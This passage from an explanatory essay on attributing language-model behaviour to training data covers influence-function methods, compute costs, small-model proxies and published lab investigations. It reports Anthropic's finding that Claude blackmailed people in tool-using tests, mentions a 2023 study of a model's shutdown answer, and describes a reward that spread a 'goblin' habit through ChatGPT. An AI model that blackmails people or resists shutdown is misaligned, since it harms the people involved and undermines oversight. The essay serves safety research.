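The first factor is the response's influence on the new model. The second is the document's influence on the writing model's probability of producing that response. Suppose $T$ gives each of two responses to a prompt with probability 0.5, and their influences on the new model are +2 and −2. If the document raises the log-probability of the first by 0.1 and lowers that of the second by 0.1, the average product is 0.2. Calculating the change directly gives the same result, since the probabilities become about 0.55 and 0.45 and the average influence rises from 0 to 0.2.

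This estimate combines the errors of two influence functions and does not account for any filtering of the responses. It also requires training records for both models. Qwen 3 models, whose pretraining data are not public, wrote Olmo 3's preference pairs. So even for Olmo 3, one of the most open models available, outsiders cannot trace some behaviour all the way back to the training data behind it.

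### How far current methods have scaled

Grosse and colleagues used the largest model, but others have searched much more text. Chang and colleagues retrieved influential examples for an 8-billion-parameter model from 160 billion tokens, according to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025).

| Work | Largest model | Data scored |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | About 5 billion tokens for most experiments |
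| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | About 2.5 billion tokens |
| Chang and colleagues, as cited in *Large Language Model Sourcing* | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens |
| Xiao and Aranguri, with LESS | 7 billion | 378,341 preference pairs |
| Kreer and colleagues, with Bayesian influence functions | About 3 billion | 50 million tokens |

Gradient computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, the search of 160 billion tokens was about five times as large as the one on the 52-billion-parameter model. Searching the whole pretraining run of Olmo 3's larger model would take nearly 140 times as much computation as the 160-billion-token search, and the biggest commercial models would probably need far more.

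The method in the last row avoids the curvature matrix altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many sets of parameters close to the trained ones, favouring those that fit the training data well. They then check whether the loss on a training example and the measured quantity move together across the samples:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathcal{L}(z,\theta),\, f(\theta)\big).$$

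The formula follows from how the samples are weighted. The probability of sampling $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{-\sum_i \mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)}$, times a factor that keeps $\theta$ near the trained parameters. Giving $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$ multiplies this by $e^{-\epsilon\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)}$, and the derivative of the average of $f$ at $\epsilon = 0$ is minus the covariance between $f$ and $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$. In the toy model with data 1, 2 and 6, if we leave out the factor that keeps $\theta$ close, the samples have mean 3 and variance $1/3$. The covariance between $\theta$ and the loss on 6 is $-3 \times 1/3 = -1$, so the formula predicts that one more copy of 6 will raise the average of $\theta$ by 1, as the ordinary formula does.

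Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by taking gradient steps with added random noise, starting from the trained weights. At each draw, they record the loss on every training example and query. The method works at any checkpoint and for any differentiable network. They scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for the largest models.

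That small number of sequences favours the new method, because EK-FAC has to fit its curvature matrices however few sequences it scores. For a large corpus, the computation per document matters more. The speed test used about 2,000 draws, so each additional document would need about 2,000 forward passes. EK-FAC needs one forward and one backward pass per document if it shares the document's gradient among the queries. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the Bayesian method would take nearly 700 times as much computation as EK-FAC for each extra document. This probably helps explain the 50-million-token limit that Kreer and colleagues give in their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. That limit is 1% of the number of tokens that Grosse and colleagues searched in most experiments.

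The evidence on accuracy comes from smaller models. In retraining tests on an image classifier, the Bayesian scores predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters they did worse, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling parameters for language models. The researchers did not run retraining tests on the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

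### What a larger attribution would cost

Xiao and Aranguri's LESS ranking took 128 H100-hours for 378,341 pairs on a 7-billion-parameter model. Purely as an illustration, assume that the cost grows in proportion to both the number of examples and the size of the model. Ten million examples on a model 100 times larger would then take

$$128 \times \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{378{,}341} \times 100 \approx 340{,}000 \text{ H100-hours},$$

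or about $680,000 at $2 an hour.

Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s. That is 1.4 million H100-hours, or $2.75 million at the same price. Training a 700-billion-parameter model would take about 30 million H100-hours if scaled up in the same way. Ranking the ten million examples would take around 1% as many.

Post-training is a fairer comparison, since the ten million examples would come from there. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days, or up to 220,000 H100-hours, and would take up to 4.8 million H100-hours at the larger size. The ranking would take about 7% of that. But the 9 days included repeated runs to choose settings, so a single post-training run would take less than 4.8 million H100-hours.

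The compute required could be well above the linear estimate. Reasoning traces can be many times longer than ordinary chat replies, and the compute for EK-FAC's matrix decompositions grows with the cube of a layer's width. If a model becomes 100 times larger by growing equally in width and depth, each grows by a factor of about 4.6. The decompositions then take about 100 times as much compute per layer, across 4.6 times as many layers, or about 460 times as much in total.

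Testing the ranking could easily cost more than producing it. A comparison with twelve runs per condition means repeating the training stage 24 times.

### Whether a small model can stand in

A small model could score the data using less computing power, if it responds to data in the same way as the large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training language models of different sizes on ten data mixes and comparing their losses on six test sets. A mix that helped a model with 57 million parameters generally also helped one with 760 million, which used 175 times as much computing power. This could hold even on tests where the small model did no better than guessing. The relationship was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models.

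These results concern whole data mixes, such as training on Wikipedia instead of another source. For individual examples, the researchers tested attribution on image classifiers. On ImageNet, the linear datamodelling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when they used a model 1,000 times smaller, though 0.21 is already low. They also used small language models to choose pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model, which always beat random selection. The benefit began to shrink when the small model's training compute fell to a quarter of the large one's. Choosing individual examples therefore seems to need a closer match in size than comparing whole data mixes.

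*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a compressed version of the large model is a better proxy for selecting fine-tuning data than the usual choice, a smaller model from the same family. Its method, IProX, replaces each weight matrix with a product of two thinner ones, keeping the directions in which inputs and gradients tend to be large, and then trains the compressed model to match the original's gradients and outputs. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the data selected using a 1.5-billion-parameter compressed version was better than the data selected using the standard 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

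A toy experiment in the same paper suggests why. When the researchers compressed a four-layer network in the ordinary way, its loss stayed fairly stable, but its influence scores soon stopped agreeing with the original's. A small model's good performance is therefore not enough reason to trust its ranking of the data. The paper's main experiments, like those in *LESS*, evaluate the selected data by benchmark scores, which are weaker evidence about attribution.

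The evidence is less encouraging for tracing a particular behaviour. Paulo and colleagues found that the most harmful examples differ considerably even between models of similar size, and in the 2023 study the smallest model's top documents for the shutdown answer mostly shared only its wording. A small model seems a reasonable guide to which broad source of data matters, but it doesn't seem to reliably identify the examples that caused a large model to misbehave.

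Before relying on a small model, a developer can check it by scoring a random sample of examples with both the small model and the large one. In the illustration above, scoring 10,000 examples with the large model would take about 340 H100-hours. Agreement across the sample doesn't guarantee agreement at the top of the ranking, so the developer should also rescore the small model's top examples with the large model.

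### What laboratories report about their own models

No public report from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe a laboratory using influence functions to explain a production assistant's behaviour. Laboratories may use them without saying so, and system cards can run to hundreds of pages, so a mention may have been missed. The published investigations instead compare groups of data or change the training.

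In Anthropic's post on blackmail, for example, Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible causes and did not score individual training examples. The safety training might have encouraged the behaviour, other training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had gaps that left the model to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. They now think the third is largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of chat without tools, whereas in the blackmail tests the model acted through tools.

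To test this, researchers trained base models on new documents before fine-tuning, including stories, mostly unrelated to blackmail, about AI systems that behave well. After training on a large set of stories and documents about Claude's principles, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name, which fits the idea that it was falling back on a character from pretraining.

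Kutasov and colleagues think that the model probably learned to expect such behaviour from science fiction, as the 2023 rankings would suggest. But they added good stories without removing bad ones, and added stories can counteract a behaviour whatever its origin. The result is therefore good evidence that the remedy works, but weaker evidence that science fiction was the cause. They also argue against the first two explanations, citing the fact that the improvements survived reinforcement learning. That experiment used environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about whether training on other tasks, such as coding, had contributed to the behaviour.

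Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI traced the increase using records that no outsider has. The company found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Staff then compared rollouts for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour the rollouts with those words.

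This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those in other responses. During training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, which suggests the habit had spread. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's SFT data, and describes a loop in which the model's rewarded outputs become training data for later models.

The comparison of rollouts is strong evidence that the reward favoured goblins. The evidence that it caused the wider habit is less direct, because OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without that reward. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Fewer goblins in a later model's output would support the explanation, but would not show whether removing the reward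 or filtering the data had mattered more.
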